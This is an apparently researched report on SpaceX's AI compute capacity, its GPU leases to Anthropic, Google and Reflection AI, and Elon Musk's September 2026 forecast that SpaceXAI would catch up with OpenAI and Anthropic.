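# Computing power and SpaceX's attempt to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic in AI

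## The companies and how computing power is counted

On 24 September 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, predicted that the company could match the best AI models of OpenAI and Anthropic in two to three months and lead in about six (Forbes Italia, *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic*, 25 September 2026). He added that bringing huge amounts of computing power online quickly is very hard.

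OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Both began as AI companies. SpaceX has owned an AI lab only since 2026, when two businesses that Musk already controlled merged. People in the field call computing power "compute" and count it in several units that do not convert neatly into one another.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk helped found OpenAI more than a decade ago and came to dislike it. This was part of why he started a rival, xAI, in 2023 and built a chatbot named Grok, according to the Associated Press report *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026). In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network once called Twitter. SpaceX then acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to the preliminary prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026). The "AI segment"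 in SpaceX's accounts therefore combines data centers, Grok and X, and its revenue is not that of an AI lab alone.

xAI was in poor shape when SpaceX took it over. The last two of the eleven researchers Musk had recruited to start the lab left in March 2026 (Banks, 2026, *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack*). About two weeks earlier, Musk had complained that xAI's coding tools could not keep up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Executives from SpaceX and Tesla came in to assess the remaining staff and dismissed some of them. That spring, Musk blamed the trouble on how the company was built, but a shortage of chips could also have contributed.

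SpaceX went public on 12 June, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). In its prospectus, the company had proposed to sell about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or roughly $75 billion in total. The AI segment accounted for 61 percent of the $20.7 billion that SpaceX's three segments spent on capital equipment in 2025, and for 76 percent of such spending in the first quarter of 2026.

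On 6 July the lab announced a new name, SpaceXAI, in a post that Gizmodo (2026) greeted with relief at no longer having to explain who owned xAI. The last change before Musk's forecast was a purchase. Cursor, a popular AI coding assistant from the San Francisco startup Anysphere, had given SpaceX an option in April: buy the company, or pay $10 billion to work together. SpaceX chose in June to buy it for $60 billion, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), and the deal took effect on 14 August, as Verdict (2026) reported from a regulatory filing. SpaceX gained a customer base of software engineers. Cursor's own announcement, which The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* quotes, gave access to SpaceX's GPUs as the means of building stronger models. (A GPU is the kind of chip, mostly from Nvidia, on which SpaceX trains and runs its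 models.)

### What a lab does with its chips

Most of the compute used to develop a new model goes to work other than the final training run, the long calculation that produces the released version. Researchers first run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they later discard. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs probably make up a larger share of calculations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long, carefully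 tuned run.

The split matters to a company trying to catch up. If most compute goes into finding out what works, a follower that can learn this from the leaders' publications or their models' answers should be able to skip part of the search. Denain and Wu tested this by checking whether followers put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was barely larger. Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion because their sample had only three companies.

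Once a model is finished, the lab needs computing power to run it, which is called inference. Every question a user asks uses some of that power. The research group Epoch AI estimated from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

All of this work can run on the same GPUs, but a chip that is answering a customer isn't available for training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a hundredfold step up in pretraining would have needed some 800,000 H100 chips for months. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its GPUs to a single run for three months while customers and researchers waited, which few companies with paying users would do.

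SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, while OpenAI serves around a billion people. Because it has fewer users to serve, SpaceXAI should be able to give a larger share of the same number of chips to research than OpenAI could, as long as SpaceX does not rent those chips to someone else.

### Why more training compute has tended to give better models

The case for building ever larger data centers rests on scaling laws. When developers use ten times as much compute in training, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount across tasks as different as understanding language and writing code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the pattern holds over a millionfold range of model sizes, and training the largest of those models cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

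If each tenfold increase in training compute brings a similar gain in capability, a lab with three times a rival's compute is ahead by about half that gain (the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48), and a lab with 20 percent more is barely ahead. Adding a fixed number of chips helps a small lab far more than a large one because it increases the small lab's compute by a larger proportion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats scaling laws as observed regularities that could break down beyond the range of present experience. It also distinguishes technical gains from usefulness, citing GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as the scaling laws implied but which OpenAI still discontinued. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but its next major model, GPT-5, broke that pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used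 less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

Pretraining alone no longer determines how good a finished model is, because developers change models a great deal in post-training and choose their data more carefully than they once did. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates a "capability boundary" for each task, a level near the top of the scores that models with a given amount of pretraining compute have reached after post-training. It then checks whether a boundary fitted to older models still predicts newer ones. On this view, compute indicates what a lab can achieve, though a badly run lab can fall well short of it.

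SpaceX made a stronger claim to investors, writing that for complex reasoning and for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), "compute is directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". The correlation generally holds, but SpaceX was asking the public to pay for data centers when it made the claim. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an account closer to the evidence. A lab with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, yet the Chinese lab DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

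### Chips, watts and operations

Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the common yardstick, rather than simply counting chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) a chip can perform each second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses the 16-bit figure.

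H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed and leave out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's H800 would count as about one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, even though its memory and connections are weaker. A large training run would be slower on H800s because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

Companies prefer to describe their computing power in terms of electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW), and measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity. Outsiders can check power more easily than chip counts, since turbines and substations are hard to hide, but it doesn't show how efficient the chips are. Some of the power goes to cooling and other overhead. Engineers express this as power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses.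 At a ratio of 1.25, a site drawing 100 MW has 80 MW for its computers.

The last unit, the FLOP, measures work done. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs. Chip specifications use the same abbreviation in FLOP per second, which measures speed.

### From an announcement to a researcher's chips

A gigawatt announced in a press release is very different from one that a company's own researchers can use to train a model. The table shows a hypothetical 1 GW project as it moves through the categories.

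| Category | What it counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Everything the company has said it will build, with or without chips and a power supply | 1,000 MW |
| Under construction | The part on which building work has begun but not finished | 300 MW |
| Nameplate | The rated power of the finished part | 500 MW |
| Operating | The power that installed, working chips and their cooling draw on a given day | 400 MW |
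| Available to the owner's researchers | What remains after leases to other companies and inference for users | 150 MW |

SpaceX tends to use terms from the upper rows of the table. Its glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" facilities as those designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more, so a site can qualify even if its chips draw much less.

A company's computing power also depends on whether one counts what it owns or what it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. SpaceX owns its data centers and, as Epoch AI points out, has begun to rent some of that capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Comparing what each company owns would therefore make SpaceX look stronger than comparing what each uses. In August 2026 SpaceX reported compute capacity of 1.4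 GW, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, according to Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026). That figure alone does not show how much of the capacity SpaceXAI could use.

Companies also spend the research compute for a model several months before they release it, so Denain and Wu match each period of spending to models released a quarter later. When a fleet more than triples in a year, the latest capacity figure overstates the computing power behind the models already on sale. A model released a few months later may benefit from chips that have not yet affected any benchmark results.

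### From power to chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that peak the run achieves (its utilization), and the time in seconds. For example, if a lab uses 50,000 chips on one run for 90 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent utilization, the run takes about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

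- Peak speed of the cluster: 50,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 1.25 × 10^20 FLOP per second
- Speed at 40 percent utilization: 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- Seconds in 90 days: 90 × 86,400 = 7.8 million
- Size of the run: about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP

If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the cluster draws 100 MW.

The chip's speed and power draw are both assumptions. Denain and Wu give the H800, and so the H100, a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The assumed chip is about two and a half times as fast, so 50,000 of them equal roughly 126,000 H100s, at 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The same division gives 1.9 kilowatts for 2023 and 1.6 for 2024, so 0.8 is plausible for a cluster of newer chips, if a little optimistic.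 At OpenAI's 2025 average, the example would need about 138 MW. This is a loose check, since Epoch worked out the chip numbers partly from the power figures.

Utilization is the least certain of these numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of how leading AI companies will use their chips, also assumes 40 percent. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s. They assume less for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards success. At 20 percent, the same chips perform half as much computation in 90 days, about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

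Under the original assumptions, a full gigawatt would power 500,000 such chips, which could perform 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. But no lab uses all its compute for final training runs. If a lab gave half its compute to research and a tenth of that half to final runs, roughly the proportions estimated for OpenAI, the final runs would average 5 percent of the total, or about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP over the period. That is half of what the 100 MW cluster achieves when it is used only for a final run. A lab can concentrate its chips on one big run for a few months, but only by taking them away from experiments and users.

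## What Musk said about catching up

Musk made the forecast in a few posts on X on 24 September, hours before a White House state dinner with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also attended. Forbes Italia linked to two of the posts and quoted them in Italian. IT Home, a Chinese technology outlet, published a fuller text the next morning, which the portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) carried as *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026). Both versions are translations, so they are not a reliable guide to the finer points of Musk's wording, though IT Home left the phrase "Hardware is hard" in English.

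In the first post, Musk said he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX would have a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 in two to three months. Both were frontier models, among the most capable available at the time. A user replied that it was all over for SpaceXAI because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better by then. Musk answered that SpaceX would keep accelerating, and that its AI effort was only three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI. He wrote that SpaceX would reach "pole position" in about six months if its "second derivative", the rate at which its progress was speeding up, stayed strong.

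The two X posts that Forbes Italia linked went up about 37 minutes apart, based on the times encoded in their post numbers. The six-month claim looks more like a quick answer to a heckler than a schedule worked out by a research team.

The heckler had a point, because matching Fable and GPT-6 as they stood in September would bring SpaceX level with its rivals only if they had released nothing better since. Musk, who gave himself until some time between 24 November and 24 December to match them, didn't dispute this. He made a second, bolder forecast, which falls due in late March 2027.

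The first forecast is also vague about what counts as success. Musk wrote of having such a model, but a lab can have a model for weeks before customers see it. The headline of a Russian report by Jin (2026), *SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable*, described a plan to release one. InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026), more carefully described this as Musk's own forecast, not a confirmed launch date.

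### What a strong second derivative would do

If a model's ability is a score that changes over time, the first derivative is how fast the score rises, say in points per month, and the second derivative is how fast that rate rises. Musk's condition was therefore that SpaceX's rate of improvement should keep increasing. Even a lab that improves quickly stays the same number of points behind if the leader improves just as fast.

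In a hypothetical example of the condition, two labs start out improving by 4 points a month, and one trails the other by 15 points. The leader's pace stays the same, while the follower's monthly rate rises by 1 point every month. After *t* months the follower has gained an extra ½*t*² points, so the gap is 15 − ½*t*². It closes when *t*² = 30, after about 5.5 months.

With these numbers the follower reaches the leader's *starting* score much sooner, after about 2.8 months (the solution to 4*t* + ½*t*² = 15). By then the leader has improved too and is still 11 points ahead. So Musk's two dates can both be right, and so can the user who said that the rivals would have something better in two to three months. But to catch up by the later date, the follower has to more than double its pace over the 5.5 months, from 4 points a month to 9.5.

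If the leader's monthly rate also rises, the time to catch up depends on the difference between the two accelerations. It equals the square root of (30 divided by that difference).

| Monthly rise in the leader's rate (follower's: 1 point) | Time until the follower draws level |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.5 months |
| 0.25 points | 6.3 months |
| 0.5 points | 7.7 months |
| 0.8 points | 12.2 months |
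| 1 point | Never |

The follower's starting pace also matters. If the follower begins 2 points a month slower than a leader with a steady pace, the gap widens to 17 points after two months and closes only 7.8 months from the start. An outsider watching for the first two months would conclude that the follower was losing ground.

Nobody outside SpaceX can easily check whether its second derivative is strong. Estimating acceleration requires at least three measurements on a scale where every point represents the same amount of progress, and a lab that releases a major model every few months provides few measurements. Benchmark scores also have a maximum, and the last points before it may be much harder to gain than the first.

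Adding computing power doesn't necessarily produce this kind of acceleration. The scaling laws tie gains to proportional growth, so a lab whose compute grows by the same percentage every month improves at a steady rate, and the second derivative of its progress is zero. Chips alone would make improvement accelerate only if that percentage kept rising. If SpaceX's reported capacity grew by the same proportion as in the past year, it would go from 1.4 to 4.9 GW by August 2027. Leaving aside better chips and leases to other companies, this would only hold the rate of improvement constant. An acceleration strong enough to win in six months would probably have to come in large part from better research, or from giving SpaceXAI a bigger share of the chips SpaceX already had.

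### Hardware as an obstacle or an advantage

After the six-month forecast, according to IT Home's text, Musk wrote that once a model is far more intelligent than a class of tasks requires, the extra intelligence is pointless, and that nobody needs to put a brain of Newton's caliber in a toaster. He also wrote that hardware is hard and that bringing vast computing power online quickly is harder still. He said SpaceX had already shown extraordinary ability to do this and would only get better.

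The hardware passage can be read as a concession that SpaceXAI is waiting for its chips, and that the six months are roughly the wait. Musk had just said that SpaceX was behind and would need months to catch up, and the next difficulty he named was getting computing power into service. Of the September reports, Jin's of 26 September comes closest to saying this. In Jin's paraphrase, Musk called the hardware side of AI infrastructure "a separate problem", but one that he thought SpaceX had already proved very effective at solving.

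Others interpreted the forecast the opposite way. A day later, InternetUA described computing infrastructure as one of the main advantages Musk was betting on, citing SpaceX's existing capacity and expansion plans.

Musk's wording fits the second reading better. He attributed SpaceX's lag to how new its AI effort was, and did not write that it had too few chips or that more chips would have produced a better Grok. He described hardware as difficult in general, and the only company he discussed in connection with it was SpaceX, which he praised. This suggests that he saw hardware as an advantage for SpaceX over its competitors.

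IT Home did not mark where one of Musk's posts ended and the next began, so the hardware passage may have been a reply to a different user. But Musk had raised the same theme in February 2026, when he argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint that it is very difficult to build power plants for AI on Earth and that people "who have lived in software land" were about to have "a hard lesson in hardware". He was referring to people outside SpaceX and making the case for putting data centers in space, a service that SpaceX, as a rocket company, could sell.

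He made the point again on 4 August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he said SpaceX was uniquely placed to dominate the race to build computing power. He said its advantage was its rocket scientists, whom he likened to the Yankees playing a Little League team. SpaceX had just spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in a single quarter.

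So the September posts are poor evidence that Musk thought a lack of computing power was holding SpaceX back. It is still plausible that even a company good at building data centers needs time to build them, and that some of the capacity SpaceXAI was counting on had yet to arrive. Musk neither makes this weaker claim in the posts nor rules it out.

### Deadlines and the record behind them

The September forecast was at least the second time that year that Musk had predicted catching up. In the spring he had said that xAI would "catch up this year". Teslarati reported that he put the company about seven months behind the leaders at the time. He added that by 2029 it would be so far ahead that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second. Recent benchmarks, including those for Grok 4.2, had shown Grok trailing its rivals.

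The two promises are consistent only if catching up means reaching a level that the leaders have already passed. A model as good as September's Fable, finished before Christmas, would then fulfil the spring promise. If catching up means matching whatever Anthropic and OpenAI have at the time, the deadline had slipped from the end of December to about the end of March.

In between, Musk had asked for far more patience. *Elon Musk Doubled Down On This Massive Bet*, a commentator's video from about early June, relays a statement in which he agreed that SpaceX did not yet have the best model and said its strategy was to control the best hardware. He was already pointing out that the lab was three years old and Anthropic twice that, and he invited people to see where things stood in three years. He also recalled that SpaceX itself had achieved little of note after three years and looked finished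 after six, following three failed launches in a row. This summary is secondhand and its wording may be loose. If it is roughly right, Musk's horizon for judging the lab went from about nine months in the spring to three years in June and six months in September.

The argument from age has some merit, since a lab accumulates know-how, data and staff over time. But it doesn't explain why the gap should close in the next six months. It also overstates SpaceXAI's continuity. Musk was rebuilding the lab without its founding researchers, so much of the organization was well under three years old.

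Musk's past predictions give little reason to rely on his dates. Forbes Italia reports that he repeatedly predicted fully driverless Teslas during the 2010s, and that none is yet available for wide public use. In 2011 he thought a person could reach Mars within a decade, but NASA now expects that to happen in the 2030s. Critics of the spring promise also compared it with his earlier predictions. One critic, cited by Teslarati, mentioned a 2023 assurance that Tesla's self-driving software was nearly ready.

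At least one of Musk's forecasts was correct. In a video of a staff meeting that Fortune (2026) described in mid-August, he said that AI revenue could overtake the revenue of all SpaceX's other businesses as soon as September. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites SpaceX filings that show $7.6 billion from AI solutions and infrastructure in the third quarter, out of $14.6 billion in total. This was easier to predict than whether a model will be the best in the world, because it depended largely on renting out data centers under contracts that SpaceX had already signed. Building the best model depends on research that nobody has done yet and on what two competitors do.

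Musk also had an interest in making the forecast, because he runs a newly listed company that was betting heavily on AI. An optimistic post may help him with investors and recruits who believe it, and does him almost no harm if it proves wrong. The forecast also seems at odds with another position he took that September. According to Forbes Italia, he backed a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI development needed to slow down.

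### What he conceded in public and told his staff

Musk's admissions deserve more trust than his promises because they run against his interest. On 9 July he acknowledged that Anthropic was the front-runner and said "I was clearly wrong". Zimmermann (2026) quotes him in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* as saying that no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable" (Mythos is another Anthropic model) and that Anthropic would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon". Musk said this eleven weeks before the user on X told him that the leaders would keep improving.

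Musk said much the same in August to the staff of Cursor, in a video meeting on the day SpaceX announced that it had completed its purchase of the startup. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. He also said that Grok was not the leader in its market and "desperately needs to catch up", in The Information's paraphrase, which Gizmodo quotes. Musk explained the hurry by saying that he expected AI models to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX needed to build the technology before other companies did.

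On 23 November, the New York Times reported, based partly on internal messages, that Musk had recently told employees SpaceX was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it could earn more by renting computing power to rivals than by devoting all of it to its own AI products. 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) gives a detailed account of the report in Chinese. In a group chat with hundreds of engineers from the AI unit, which SpaceX had by then renamed SpaceXSI, Musk posted figures showing how far the company trailed. He had some engineers post there every week to justify their use of expensive GPUs. In August he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

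Musk also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, links the threat to the rent Anthropic and Google were paying for the same capacity. SpaceX did not comment on the Times report, according to Ehsan.

The chat got its new name in August, the same month as the Yankees comparison. The two are consistent, because one is about building data centers and the other about building models. Together they suggest that Musk then saw computing power as the part of the AI business that SpaceX did well and models as the part it did badly. He is unlikely to have reversed this view by 24 September and expressed the change only in a line about hardware being hard.

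By November, Musk was giving his engineers a different measure of success from the one in his September posts. "The only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks," he told them, adding that a company unable to pay for its GPUs either goes bankrupt or becomes a computer rental company. Ehsan points out that a rented chip earns money every month, while a chip used to train a model that trails its rivals may earn nothing, so renting is better by this measure until Grok closes the gap. The tenants' payments also help fund models at Anthropic and Google that could widen the gap. Musk's toaster remark in September had already pointed this way, since a model that is good enough for its task and cheap to run can bring in more per chip than a cleverer one. The change also makes "pole position" harder to judge, because in September it meant having a better model than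 Fable or GPT-6.

A chief executive has reason to exaggerate the gap to staff, so that they work harder, and to play it down to investors. But Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI unit, also stressed several times at a staff meeting in November that SpaceX was behind Anthropic, according to 凤凰网. SpaceX's changes to its projects also suggest that it believed it was behind, since companies rarely shut down products to support a claim they don't believe. It closed its AI companions project in September. In the fall it moved Tesla engineers from Digital Optimus, an attempt to train Grok as an office worker, to Grok's core models and coding. In November Nicolls broke up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, to align its resources with key business priorities.

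The testimony that SpaceX trailed is therefore about as strong as testimony can be, but the reason it trailed is much less clear. In March Musk said the lab had been built wrong, while in June and September he said it was young. He came closest to describing a shortage of chips in his threat over wasted GPUs, but that shortage was partly his own doing, because every GPU an engineer used was one SpaceX could have rented out. A lab held back mainly by a lack of computing power would normally keep what it had. Musk's name for the chat implies that SpaceX sold compute because its models couldn't compete, rather than that a lack of compute had held the models back. He may also have needed the money, since a newly listed company has to show revenue and a lease brings it in at once.

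## What SpaceX had built and what it rented to others

By late September 2026, SpaceX's two data centers in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, had a combined rating of about 1.7 GW. Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI had signed contracts to rent a large part of that. The rest, probably between 0.8 and 1.1 GW, was available for Grok and SpaceX's other AI products.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

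xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024 in the shell of an existing factory. In its prospectus, SpaceX put the time needed to get the first group of chips running at 122 days there and 91 days at Colossus 2. It compared this with about two years for a new 100 MW data center. The comparison is a little generous to SpaceX, because the two years are for building on empty land. Still, SpaceX added a full gigawatt in the year to June 2026.

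The hardware news site Wccftech reported in May 2026 that Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Most were H100s and H200s, and about 30,000 were newer GB200s. TensorFeed, an AI news site, put the power of Colossus 1 at roughly 300 MW. Wccftech reported that Colossus 2 had more than 550,000 GPUs, a mix of GB200s and the still newer GB300s.

The two sites together had 1.4 GW at the end of June. Subtracting the first site's share leaves about 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, or 2 kilowatts for each of its 550,000 GPUs. The newsletter robonomics priced Google's lease at about $50 billion per gigawatt in *SpaceX*, an analysis of the prospectus. If that price is for a year, it also works out at 2 kilowatts per GPU.

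| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types | H100, H200, some GB200 | GB200, GB300 |
| GPUs, mid-2026 | Over 220,000 | Over 550,000 |
| Power, end of June 2026 | About 0.3 GW | About 1.1 GW (by subtraction) |
| Power per GPU | 1.4 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Time to start the first group of chips | 122 days | 91 days |

In early June SpaceX still gave a total of about 1.0 GW for both Colossus sites, which left 0.7 GW for Colossus 2. That is enough for 350,000 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each, so some of the 550,000 counted there were probably waiting for power or still on order. SpaceX also claimed to be the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale" training cluster, meaning one whose chips can all work on a single job, but Colossus 2 had only that 0.7 GW.

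### Capacity and spending

In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) put its "nameplate compute" at 1.4 GW as of 30 June, up from 1.0 GW three months earlier. This confirms the figure that newspapers reported in August. According to a note to the sentence on capacity, the release corrects a typographical error in the copy SpaceX gave the Securities and Exchange Commission.

SpaceX put its nameplate capacity on 30 September at 1.7 GW, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). This is the figure closest in date to Musk's posts of 24 September. If SpaceX built at a steady pace over the summer, it had 1.68 GW on the day of the posts.

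The 1.0 GW rating probably covers the computers but not the cooling, because SpaceX described it in the prospectus as "compute power", with further power available for data center operations.

SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on capital equipment for AI in the second quarter, 86 percent of the company's total. In the first half of the year it spent $23.6 billion, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025. Fortune calculated that the whole company's second-quarter spending came to $73.5 billion at an annual rate, well above the $48.7 billion analysts had forecast for the year. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the company's quarterly total rose again in the third quarter, to $19.6 billion. If AI's share stayed the same, about $17 billion of that was for AI.

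SpaceX needed workers as well as money to build. In early October it offered employees 20 percent extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis or in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. EconoTimes, citing an internal email that Business Insider had seen, adds that SpaceX considered construction experience an advantage. Since SpaceX was sending rocket staff to building sites, it was probably shorter of people to install chips than of chips or cash.

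### The leases

Anthropic signed first, in May 2026, agreeing to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. According to the June version of the prospectus, it gets about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. If that includes all 220,000 at Colossus 1, about 105,000 are at Colossus 2, though Robonomics estimates 95,000. TensorFeed describes the contract as covering the full output of Colossus 1, which omits the GPUs at Colossus 2.

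Anthropic paid reduced rent in May and June while SpaceX handed over the chips in stages. Contracts with such ramp periods need careful reading, because a tenant may have many of its chips before the full rent is due. Two months at full price would have come to $2.5 billion, but SpaceX booked $1.6 billion in the second quarter from all its new compute agreements combined.

Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the 20 May filing quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). By 3 June SpaceX had amended the text so that this right began only after the first three months. Those months ended in August, after which SpaceX could take its chips back by giving notice. If it had done so on 24 September, the day Musk made his forecast, it would have had them back on 23 December. That is one day before the end of the two to three months he gave himself to match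 Fable and GPT-6, and three months before he expected to lead.

SpaceX told investors that the agreements allowed it to reallocate the capacity to its own projects if needed. Press reports later described an expansion of the rental to Anthropic instead, which would raise Anthropic's payments to $3.1 billion a month by December, two and a half times the original rent.

Google signed a deal on 5 June to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. Its full payments run from October 2026 to June 2029, according to *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an anonymous online guide to the share sale. Google competed with SpaceX in AI but also reportedly owned around 6 percent of the company, according to Robonomics.

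Reports differ on how much Google pays. Some give $920 million a month, which is the better guide to the full rent because it comes from SpaceX's disclosure of the deal. It also fits the price of about $11.50 per GPU-hour that robonomics derived from the contract. Others give about $800 million a month, or just under $10 per GPU-hour. That figure could be an average that includes discounted months, or a loose rounding.

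Reflection AI, which develops open-source models, is the smallest of the three. It pays $150 million a month, starting in July, for GB300s at Colossus 2. The deal runs through 2029 and is worth up to $6.3 billion, according to techyes' *SpaceX is leasing AI compute to Reflection, too* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. At Google's price per chip, $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs.

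| Tenant | GPUs | Full monthly rent | Full rent runs | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original lease | 325,000 | $1.25 billion | July 2026 to May 2029 | $5.27 |
| Google | 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | $11.46 |
| Reflection AI | About 18,000 (estimate) | $150 million | July 2026 to December 2029 | $11.46 (assumed) |

Anthropic seems to have paid less than half as much per chip as Google, but most of its chips were older. If each of its 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 cost the same as Google's, they account for $878 million of its monthly rent. The remaining $372 million comes to $2.32 an hour for each GPU at Colossus 1, which is plausible for H100s and H200s. So Google's price is reasonable to use for other leases of new chips. At that price, the extra $1.85 billion a month in Anthropic's expansion would pay for about 221,000 more GPUs.

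### What was left for Grok

The subtraction starts from 1.7 GW and needs several assumptions.

- A GPU at Colossus 1 takes 1.4 kilowatts and one at Colossus 2 takes 2.0.
- All the capacity that SpaceX added over the summer was at Colossus 2, which makes about 920,000 GPUs in total by late September.
- Anthropic's original lease covers all of Colossus 1 and 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2.
- Reflection and the expanded Anthropic lease pay Google's price per chip.

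The power per chip comes from the same nameplate ratings as the total. The result therefore holds whether or not those ratings include cooling.

| Step | GPUs | Power | Left for SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in late September | 920,000 | 1.70 GW | 1.70 GW |
| Anthropic at Colossus 1 | 220,000 | 0.30 GW | 1.40 GW |
| Anthropic at Colossus 2, original lease | 105,000 | 0.21 GW | 1.19 GW |
| Reflection AI | 18,000 | 0.04 GW | 1.15 GW |
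| Google | 110,000 | 0.22 GW | 0.93 GW |
| Anthropic's expansion, in full | 221,000 | 0.44 GW | 0.49 GW |

On 24 September Anthropic and Reflection were paying full rent on the leases in the first three deductions, which left SpaceX at most about 1.15 GW for itself. The last two rows depend on delivery dates. Google was not yet paying full rent, but it may have received some chips early, as Anthropic did in May. Anthropic's expansion was not due to reach full size until December. The 0.49 GW in the bottom row is what SpaceX would have had left if it had delivered everything by September, which is very unlikely.

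SpaceX's revenue helps narrow the range. The company earned $7.02 billion from AI solutions and infrastructure in the third quarter, a category that excludes advertising. The original Anthropic lease brought in $3.75 billion of this and Reflection $0.45 billion. Grok subscriptions and other products had earned about $0.6 billion in the second quarter. If they earned the same in the third quarter, about $2.2 billion is unexplained.

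Some of the $2.2 billion came from Cursor, which SpaceX had owned since 14 August. But to earn all of it in the 48 days to the end of September, Cursor would have needed annual revenue of about $17 billion, more than a quarter of what SpaceX paid for the company. Grok's revenue may also have grown. The sum is still hard to explain without additional rent, so SpaceX had probably leased out more chips by September than the first three deductions cover.

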